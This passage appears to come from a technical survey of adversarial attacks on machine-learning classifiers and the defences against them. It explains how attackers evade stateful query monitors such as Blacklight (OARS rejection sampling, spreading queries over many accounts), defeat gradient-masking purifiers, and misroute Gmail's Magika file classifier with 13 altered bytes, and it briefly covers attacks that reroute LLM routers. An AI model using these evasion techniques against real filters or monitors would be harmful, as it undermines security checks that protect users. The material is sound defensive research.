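Here c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but lets users put 1,000 photos in an album. X allows 2,400 posts a day. From these published rules, the paper estimates that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one that passes.

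An attacker can exchange one kind of query for the other. The binary search above cost the fraudster two blocked payments out of four. If the fraudster instead raises x1 from 0 in steps of 0.0625, nine payments pass and the tenth, at 0.625, fails. The answer is equally precise, for ten queries and a single block. (The "eggs" in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.)

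Debenedetti and colleagues tried a version of RayS with this kind of search against a commercial detector of sexual images. It needed more queries than ordinary RayS (311 versus 225), but far fewer were flagged (79 versus 172). If a platform restricts accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

Avoiding flagged queries can require too many passing ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that the corresponding version of HopSkipJump sends about a million passing queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts, but staying within the daily posting limit takes about 400. Their own search places the next query 1/(c + 1) of the way from the passing end of the interval to the flagged end, where c is the cost of a flagged query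 divided by the cost of a passing one. With c = 1 this is binary search, and with a very large c it becomes the step-by-step search. At c = 3, the fraudster would try x1 = 0.25 first.

### The case for watching the query history

A filter that flags queries one at a time ignores how they relate to each other. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) compares an attacker with unlimited queries to someone guessing passwords by brute force, and argues that operators should judge the query history as well. A defence that does so is called stateful. The argument for it runs as follows:

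1. A query attack has to send many inputs that resemble one another.
2. The operator can recognize an input that resembles earlier ones.
3. So an operator who keeps a history can stop the attack before it succeeds.

In practice, monitoring query history also assumes that the attacker cannot evade detection by switching accounts and that honest users rarely send inputs that closely resemble one another.

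*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the main systems compare queries. The account-based method that Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2020 uses a neural network trained to turn similar-looking images into lists of numbers that are close together. For each new query, it finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is too small, the operator bans the account.

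Blacklight, from 2022, keeps one history for all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short runs of pixels and computes a hash of each run, a short code that changes completely if any value in the run changes. It stores 50 of these codes per image and rejects a new query that shares too many with an earlier one. Because the values are rounded first, a tiny change to the image usually leaves most codes intact. If a bank rounded payments to one decimal place, the fraudster's last two tries, 0.625 and 0.5625, would both become 0.6 and match.

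### Attackers who adapt

Some attackers send the operator few queries or none. A transfer attack needs to send only the final input, and someone who owns a car with a sign classifier can test it in a garage. Attacks that do query a service are tending to use fewer queries, which weakens the assumption that an attack takes many. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. A small number of queries cannot fully explain this, since Li and colleagues found that when Blacklight catches an ordinary attack, it does so after about five queries on average. The queries must also have differed enough from one another for Blacklight not to match them.

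Feng and colleagues challenged the second premise. When a stateful defence rejects a query, the rejection reveals that the query was too similar to an earlier one. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses these rejections to find the smallest spacing between queries that the defence allows. It then keeps to that spacing and replaces any query that still gets rejected with another random one. The attacker does not need to know which defence is running.

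Researchers added OARS to six existing attacks and ran them against four defences. Every attack on Blacklight had failed without OARS, but with it, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against each defence on nearly every dataset. On ImageNet with Blacklight, NES succeeded 100% of the time with an average of 10,551 queries, while HopSkipJump succeeded only 50% of the time and took 27,620. At the usual price of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the defence added from less than $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack.

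When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight also reject queries that were less similar to one another, its false alarm rate on about a million ordinary images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. They also considered hiding rejections by answering suspicious queries with random labels. But a customer who sent the same photo twice might then get a wrong label, and an attacker might evade the classifier without altering the image.

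The results show that comparing each query with its nearest neighbor is too weak a test, not that attack queries are indistinguishable from honest ones. Li and colleagues link every new query to the most similar earlier one and examine the shape of the links. An attack repeatedly sends queries around one point and then moves to a new one, so its links form a tree, while honest queries form loose clusters. In their tests, OARS attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 4.08% against this method.

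The method needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, so the fastest attacks can finish before then. Adapted Square attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, still succeeded 20% of the time, in some cases within ten queries. OARS adjusts the distance between queries but not the shape of the sequence, so the low figure is little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who tries to disguise the tree.

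### Many accounts and similar customers

The account-based method fails against an attacker with a handful of accounts. Because it averages over 50 neighbors, an attacker can make about 50 queries from each account without being detected. Feng and colleagues needed 21 accounts for HopSkipJump, three for a newer label-only attack called SurFree and two for Square, with success rates of 98% to 100%. They also describe a simple way to test whether a service shares its history between accounts, by getting a query rejected on one account and sending it again from another.

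A shared history closes this gap, but it compares each customer's queries with every other customer's. How much that matters depends on the inputs. Two unrelated photographs rarely match in most of their pixels. The payment filter has only three inputs, and if each lies between 0 and 1 and the bank rounds it to one decimal place, only 1,331 different payments are possible. A bank with a million customers would constantly see matches between unrelated payments.

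Images from ordinary use can also be similar enough to be mistaken for an attack, as when a security camera sends repeated views of the same car park. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) fed Blacklight 200 sequences of such camera stills, 100 in a CIFAR-10 test and 100 in an ImageNet test. It flagged 196 of them as attacks. After they tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the camera sequences but caught only 94 of 200 real attack sequences.

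To fix this, Lee and colleagues also examine the history of scores, which an operator has even if the service returns only labels. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. They expect the scores of harmless look-alikes to vary without such a pattern. Their system first groups similar queries, using a similarity test that is looser than Blacklight's and mixes secret random numbers into the rounding. Once a group contains 15 queries, the system applies the Ljung–Box test to their scores, a standard statistical check for whether values in a series depend on earlier values.

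The system flagged all 200 attack sequences and none of 600 harmless ones, which included the camera stills, random photographs and noisy copies of a single image. This is good evidence that scores can separate ordinary attacks from harmless repetition. A steadily changing scene, such as a car park at dusk, would be a harder test because its scores might also drift.

There is less evidence on adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues ran OARS only against the similarity stage, with two attacks and 20 images from each dataset, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same experiment neither attack beat standard Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had recorded success rates of 82% and 98%. The adapted attacks therefore seem to have been weaker this time. An attacker who knew about the score test could also try reordering queries. Many of HopSkipJump's random samples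 do not depend on the classifier's answers to the others, and shuffling them or mixing in harmless images might hide some of the drift.

### False alarms at scale

Lee and colleagues report a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet in a test that mixed attack queries with honest ones. Their paper defines this rate in two ways, as the share of honest queries that the system flags and as the share of flagged queries that are honest. The two can differ greatly on a busy service.

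A classifier might receive 10 million queries a day, 100 of them hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile queries and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones (1% of 9,999,900). Its false positive rate is 1% when measured as a share of honest queries, and 99.9% when measured as a share of alarms. An analyst who opened alarms at random would go through about a thousand, on average, to find one hostile query.

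| Share of honest queries flagged | False alarms per day |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 |
| 0.2% (Blacklight in Feng and colleagues' test) | about 20,000 |
| 0.04% (the method of Li and colleagues) | about 4,000 |
| 0.001% | about 100 |

The last row is the only one where roughly half the alarms are real. Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Li and colleagues made 1% of their queries hostile, to imitate real conditions, and 98% of the queries their method flagged were attacks. Hostile queries are a thousand times rarer in the example above, so with the same error rates, only about 2% of flagged queries would be attacks.

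Operators can reduce the burden by acting on accounts instead of single queries. Suppose a million honest customers send ten queries each in a day, and every query has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. Only about 114 customers would get three or more alarms, while an attacker who sent all 100 hostile queries from one account would get about 99. In practice, false alarms are not independent, and the customer with the security camera might trigger one with every image. An attacker with 50 accounts could also avoid reaching three alarms on any of them by sending two queries from each.

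The right threshold also depends on what the operator does when an alarm goes off. Rejecting one photo upload delays an honest user by a few seconds, so an operator might tolerate thousands of mistakes a day. Closing an account that its owner relies on is much harder to justify on the same evidence.

### Rate limits and identity checks

A rate limit caps how many queries an account may send in a given time. It doesn't depend on how similar the queries are, so an attacker cannot evade it by making them less alike. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the median HopSkipJump attack in the table above would take 18 days on one account, but an attack that needs 50 queries would finish on the first day. Rate limits also restrict honest heavy users, such as a shop that uploads its whole catalog, so operators usually have to give them higher limits.

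The attacker can respond by opening 18 accounts and finishing in a day. Identity checks can raise the cost of switching accounts, which Li and colleagues assume is close to zero. In the image detector example, the attacker needed 25 accounts with ordinary RayS or 12 with the version that avoids flags. At $1 an account, the attacks would cost $25 and $12. If the operator required a verified identity and a false or stolen one cost $50, they would cost $1,250 and $600. That may deter someone who wants to post one banned picture but not a fraudster who can reuse a successful input many times. A bank is better placed than a photo site because every payment already belongs to an identified account holder and a run of declined payments can lock the card.

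Identity checks do little against attacks that need only two or three accounts. They are more useful in combination with the other controls, because avoiding one control can make another harder to avoid. To reduce flagged queries, an attacker has to send more passing ones, and these lie close together. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against similarity detection, but the payment example suggests that it would be hard to avoid. The fraudster who used ten queries to be blocked only once changed a single input by 0.0625 between payments. Larger changes would make the payments harder to recognize as related, but would leave the fraudster less certain of where the boundary lies.

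## Making the classifier itself resistant to evasion

Query monitoring does not make the classifier itself harder to fool, so an operator can also try to make it label altered inputs correctly. A classifier is robust at an input x, within a perturbation budget ε, if it gives the correct label to x and to every input within distance ε of x. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which it is robust.

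The payment filter's robustness can be calculated with a formula. The example payment needs an L∞ change of about 0.229 to get through, so the filter is robust there for any smaller budget. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers estimate upper and lower limits on their robust accuracy. They find the upper limit by attacking every test input and counting how many keep the correct label, since a better attack might change some of those labels too. For the lower limit, they try to prove, one input at a time, that no change within the budget alters the correct label. The share of inputs with such a proof, called certified accuracy, is a lower limit because an input without a proof may still be robust.

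The two limits can be close for a small network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a CIFAR-10 image classifier tested with an L∞ budget of 2/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to two brightness levels out of 256. A verification program proved the classifier robust on 66.04% of the test images and ran out of time on another 6.58%. The classifier's true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%.

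### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the ordinary training procedure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's search for the worst change, as Mądry and colleagues define it. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to make even that worst case cost little. In practice, training alternates between the two:

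1. The program takes a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. It holds the parameters fixed and attacks each image with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. It holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them.
4. It moves on to the next batch and computes new attacks, because the old ones were aimed at parameters that have since changed.

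For the payment filter, the second step needs no search. With a budget of 0.1, the worst change lowers the score of a fraudulent payment by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The example payment's score drops from 0.8 to 0.45, and its loss rises from 0.37 to 0.49. Training can reduce that loss by raising the score or by shrinking the weights the attacker exploits.

Shrinking weights can make a filter block honest payments, because an input that an attacker can change may also help the filter recognize honest customers. Suppose the bank stopped using account age and delivery distance, and computed only z = 2x1 − 1.2. The example payment would still score 0.8, but the absolute weights would add up to 2 instead of 3.5, so an attacker would need a change of 0.4 instead of 0.229. However, the new filter would also block an honest payment such as (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), from a long-standing customer buying something expensive.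 The original filter gave that payment a score of −0.2 and let it pass.

Adversarial training also requires much more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training round with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Because ten steps only approximate the inner maximum, a model's robustness can't be determined from its training loss and has to be measured with a separate, stronger test.

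### The best results and their price

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models in its four main categories with ordinary models. The study dates from July 2026, when the newest entry on the leaderboard was from 2024. These are the most robust models in each category (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels):

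| Images and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four use *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique that developers apply after adversarial training. It adds an operation to the network to block small variations of each internal feature around its average value.

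How much accuracy a robust model loses depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. Against the best ordinary model, the average loss ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points across the categories, partly because the best ordinary models have different designs. When Bunzel compared only models with the same architecture, the average loss was between 4.0 and 14.0 points. The same-architecture comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, but the comparison with the best ordinary model is closer to the choice an operator faces, since an operator who wants an ordinary model can pick the best design.

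Whether the robust model is worth using depends on what share of inputs are hostile. In the first row of the table, switching to it raises the error rate on legitimate inputs from 0.5% to 6.4%. If every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, the switch also lowers the error rate on hostile inputs from 100% to about 25%. If all errors are equally harmful, the switch reduces total harm only when more than about 7% of inputs are hostile. If a missed attack does a hundred times as much harm as an error on a legitimate input, that threshold falls to about 0.08%.

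Even that calculation overstates the protection the robust model provides, because it gives each attacker only one try. If an attacker has five suitable images, and each independently has a 75.28% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one gets past the classifier is 76%. High robust accuracy is more useful when each attempt is expensive or risky for the attacker.

### More data and larger models

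Larger models trained on more images do better, and Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how much. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images made in the style of CIFAR-10. For artificial images of ideal quality, their main formula for the loss under attack is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E remains however large they get.

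The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues spend computing power more efficiently. The previous best model had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same training budget, a model less than a third the size reached 71.59%, and a larger training run reached 73.71%. But the fitted curve levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics chips of the time.

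The ceiling at 90% comes partly from the test itself. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. They could not reliably recognize the original object in 727 of them, and in some the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the result undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change within the budget, here 8/255 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, never alters the true label.

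The forecast extrapolates one training method on one dataset, so a better method could beat it. *MeanSparse* has since added about 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 with a network of the same size and type and no further adversarial training.

In a later study of scale, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the success of attacks by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. The attacks used random noise, masks, inserted objects and changes of style, which are weaker than attacks that follow the model's gradient. The results therefore indicate how a larger model copes with unusual images, but not how it copes with an attacker who computes the image most likely to fool it.

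### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because the only evidence of its robustness is that the attacks tried so far have failed. Randomized smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues published it in 2019, provides a guarantee for almost any classifier. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common label.

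If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is more than one half, then no change with an L2 distance below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

The formula works because changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the change is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes cannot change. In the worst case, the classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the change, and the winning share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

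The payment filter has this kind of flat boundary. With σ = 0.5, it blocks about 76% of the noisy copies of the example payment. Φ⁻¹ of that share is about 0.70, so the certified radius is about 0.35, the same as the smallest L2 change that gets the payment through. For a network with a curved boundary, the true distance to the boundary may be larger than the certified radius.

An operator cannot try every noisy copy, so has to estimate p from a sample. If 100 copies all get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius rises to 1.60. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 samples to compute each radius and tested only 250 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If a network takes 10 milliseconds per image, 10,000 runs in sequence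 take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a car.

The classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call. The certificate guarantees only that the true majority stays the same within the radius, so an attacker who stays within it may still cause an abstention by pushing a clear vote close to a tie. The operator needs a fallback for these inputs, such as a human reviewer.

A radius of 1.16 is also small for a photograph. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. Changing each by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level, already produces an L2 distance of 1.16. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Adding a sticker or shifting the picture sideways can exceed the radius many times over, so the guarantee does not cover these changes. The guarantee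 also means only that the label would stay the same within the radius, and that label may be wrong.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides the object. Developers therefore often run a denoising model on each copy before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that denoisers misjudge the amount of noise, which hurts accuracy at larger radii. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are among the easiest images to recognize through noise, training the classifier to handle the denoised images raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

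### Checking every case

Formal verification adds no noise and analyzes the classifier as it is. A verifier takes a range for every input and calculates what range of scores can result. Suppose each input of the example payment may move by up to 0.2. Then x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the other two lie between 0.2 and 0.6. The lowest possible score is

2(0.8) − 0.6 + 0.5(0.2) − 1 = 0.1

Since this is above zero, the filter blocks every payment in the range, and the calculation is the proof.

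Neural networks are harder to verify because many of their internal units work in two modes. A common type passes on a number if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the range of possible inputs to such a unit includes both positive and negative numbers, the verifier can use a loose bound that covers both modes, or it can examine each mode separately. Thirty such units can have more than a billion combinations of modes. The leading verifiers therefore start with loose bounds and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive.

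Splitting into cases can still take too long. Ladner and colleagues describe a wider version of the CIFAR-10 classifier discussed at the start of this section. Widening it raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. The share of images on which the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image also rose, from 6.58% to 14.33%. The wider network may therefore be just as robust, but knowing whether it is would require the verifier to finish checking those images.

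At the larger budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the same tests was 35.49%, for a network that labeled 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The best model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 75.28% under attack at that budget. An operator who insists on proof has to accept a much less accurate classifier. Some of the competition's networks are large, including one with 138 million parameters. But its vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, have only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%.

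A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Verifiers often model exact arithmetic, while a deployed classifier rounds at every step, so an input very close to the boundary may get different labels on different software. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one such answer. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had an AI model write it.

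### Rejecting instead of classifying

A detector tries to recognize altered inputs so that the operator can reject them, without changing the classifier. It examines each input separately, unlike the defenses that monitor a query history. The argument for detectors is that recognizing tampering should be easier than undoing it, just as a bank clerk can spot an altered check without knowing the original amount.

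Early detectors relied on statistical differences between adversarial examples and natural images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors and bypassed them all. They concluded that the differences were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Attacks not designed to evade a detector happened to leave traces, but an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid leaving them.

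Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that the difficulty goes deeper than those ten designs. Call a detector robust at x, within distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust within ε/2:

- Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, that label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
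- If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, namely x itself.
- Whatever input it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector's label for that input must be correct too.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 yields a detector that is robust within ε. The detector rejects any input with a neighbor within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to an input with another label, the midpoint lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector rejects the altered input. It also rejects unaltered inputs near a boundary, so its ordinary accuracy is only as good as the classifier's robust accuracy. Classifiers with certificates can approximate this detector by rejecting every input they cannot certify.

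Neither construction is practical for a neural network, because the search through all nearby inputs is too large. The reduction therefore leaves open the possibility that robust detection takes far less computation than robust classification. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and building a classifier from a detector needs no additional data. A surprisingly good result for a detector thus implies an equally surprising result for a classifier, even if that classifier is too slow to run.

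Reviewers can check a detector's claimed robustness by comparing the classifier it implies with the best known classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known result in 2021 without additional data was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any in existence. None of the papers on those 12 mentioned this.

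Detection still has one advantage, the factor of two in distance. Its value depends on what the operator can do with a rejected input. A bank can telephone the customer, but a car that rejects an image of a stop sign must still either brake or keep going, and the attacker has already succeeded if the goal was to keep the sign from being read.

### Purifiers and hidden gradients

The remaining approach, purification, processes every input to remove a possible attack before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Simple purifiers blur or compress the image. Newer ones use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. The purifier adds noise to drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then turns the result back into a natural-looking image. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that this should work with any classifier, but that running a diffusion model on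 every input takes a lot of computation.

The payment filter shows how a purifier can appear to work much better than it does. Suppose the bank rounds each input to one decimal place before computing the score. A tiny change to (1.0, 0.4, 0.4) then leaves the score at 0.8, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient never changes the input, so a tester might conclude that the filter is robust at any budget.

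An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when choosing which way to change each input and use the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 as before. A change of 0.23 to each input no longer works, because the result rounds to (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) and scores 0.1. A change of 0.26 gives (0.74, 0.66, 0.14), which rounds to (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) and scores −0.25, so the payment passes. Rounding raises the change the attacker needs from 0.229 to just over 0.25, and the rest of the apparent robustness was an artifact of the test.

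Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Some defences cause it with rounding, others with random choices or with calculations so long that the gradient becomes unusable. Testers address this with an adaptive attack, which they design for the particular defence.

Adaptive attacks have defeated a large share of published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes two well-known rounds of these attacks that came after the one on the ten detectors. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients, and they got around all seven. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts the total number of broken peer-reviewed defences at over thirty. Many of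 the inventors had tested their defences with standard attacks that assumed a usable gradient.

AutoAttack reduces this risk because one of its four attacks, Square, needs no gradient. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites this as a reason to trust its results. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and doesn't adapt to the defense being tested. *MeanSparse*, for instance, blocks small variations inside the network, which could flatten the gradient in places. Its scores would be more convincing after an attack designed around that operation.

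Diffusion purifiers are especially hard to test. The attack on the rounded filter uses a method called BPDA, which runs the real purifier but replaces it with something simpler when calculating the gradient. Often the replacement just returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works against blurring and compression, which change images little. Diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the replacement points the attack in a poor direction. If such an attack fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the purifier is secure.

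A better test computes the gradient through the whole purifier, which may take several hundred steps, and averages it over many random runs. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a diffusion purifier, averages over 20 runs and reports robust accuracy on only 512 images because the test requires so much computation. With a sample that small, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so defences with similar scores could be ranked in the wrong order. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that more thorough evaluations found earlier robustness estimates for diffusion purifiers too high.

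### Whether testing is getting harder

Designing an adaptive attack has been specialist work, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it. They gave agents the code of 51 published defences and counted a defence as broken if the agent cut its accuracy to less than half. The best agent, which used a model from early 2025, broke 11. Another agent broke 18 of 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. Much of the difficulty lay in the published code, as the best agent could run only 31 of the 51 defences in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. An attempt cost a few dollars at most, and models have improved greatly since, so an operator can now reasonably expect a supplier to have tested a defence this way before selling it.

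Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation is becoming harder as research moves from classifiers to large language models. A tester can evaluate a classifier by counting wrong labels under a stated limit on the attack. With a language model, people disagree about which answers are harmful, any text may be an attack, and the provider may change the model without notice. *Position* adds that even the simple problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade.

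Their contrast holds for classifiers with fixed labels and a known model. It is weaker for deployed classifiers, because the attackers whom Gilmer and colleagues describe rarely keep to a set limit on how much they change an input, and many operators buy their classifiers from providers who update them without notice. Image classification has its own difficulties, since diffusion purifiers are hard to test.

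A test from November 2026 shows that using only one attack can miss hundreds of vulnerable images, even on well-studied models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces GRS, an attack that changes only a few pixels, by any amount. On the robust CIFAR-10 models, most of them from RobustBench, it could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Their developers had trained them to resist small changes spread across the whole image. Over all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS fooled the models on 455 images where sAA, an earlier attack of the same kind, had failed, while sAA succeeded on 263 images where GRS failed.

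## A production case: Gmail's file-type classifier

Another natural way to attack a file classifier is to change a few input values by any amount, as GRS does with pixels. Gmail uses a file classifier to decide how to check attachments for malware. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked it with the Gmail team's permission, tested six defences, and worked with Google engineers to deploy the last one.

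### A classifier that chooses the scanner

The classifier, Magika, identifies a file's type from its contents. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which distinguishes 113 types with an average F1 score of 99%. The F1 score combines how often a label is right with the share of each type's files that the model finds. Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, so a large file takes no longer than a small one.

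Gmail checks hundreds of billions of files a week, and its specialised scanners, such as those for Office documents, are too slow to run on all of them. Magika, its file-type classifier, routes each file to a suitable scanner. The file extension is a poor guide because the sender chooses it. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends the Office scanners several million files a day that they would otherwise have missed.

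An attacker who fools the router doesn't have to fool the right scanner, because the file never reaches it. Suppose the right scanner misses 5% of malicious files and the wrong one misses 60% (both figures are invented). If the attacker can get 90% of files misrouted, the share that gets through is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 54.5%

compared with 5% when the router works perfectly.

Routers that send easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive model have a similar weakness. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found that adding a short piece of text to a question could move it to the expensive model, and that text designed for one router often worked on another. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested four routers and three attack methods and measured an average success rate above 80%. These attackers get a better answer or raise the operator's costs, whereas an attacker who fools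 Gmail's router avoids a security check.

### Thirteen bytes

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail used the same ones, so anyone could attack the production router with white-box access. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might exploit the open model this way.

Nasr and colleagues assembled 1,130 files, ten of each type, and measured attacks by the number of bytes changed. They used the gradient to find the most influential bytes. When the altered files did not have to still work, changing five bytes in each made Magika mislabel 90% of them.

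A real attacker has to keep the file working, and the recipient's operating system must still recognize its type. The researchers therefore changed only parts of a file that can vary without affecting what it does, such as comments. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every file.

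Thirteen bytes are about 0.0004% of a three-megabyte file, but 0.85% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. The 0.85% figure is the fairer measure of the model's sensitivity, though the smaller figure matters more to the attacker, who can leave nearly all of the file unchanged.

The 1,130 files are weaker evidence of working malware than their number suggests. The set has only ten files in each of the seven formats, and the proof-of-concept files are the only ones in which the researchers confirmed that the malicious function survived.

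### One file through Gmail

The 90% figure measures how often files were misrouted, not how often Gmail delivered them. To test the whole system, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

The test depended on several conditions. The researchers picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect and altered it to get past older file-type tools as well as Magika. They also removed the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to its PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Gmail also blocked .exe files at upload. Without an extension, the file still opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker would have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

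The delivery proves that the route through Gmail existed, but it gives little idea of how much malware could have used it, because it involved only one file, which other scanners had already missed.

### Five defences that more computing power overcame

The operator can stop running the published parameters in production, which leaves the attacker with transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and training method, can collect similar files, and can train surrogate models.

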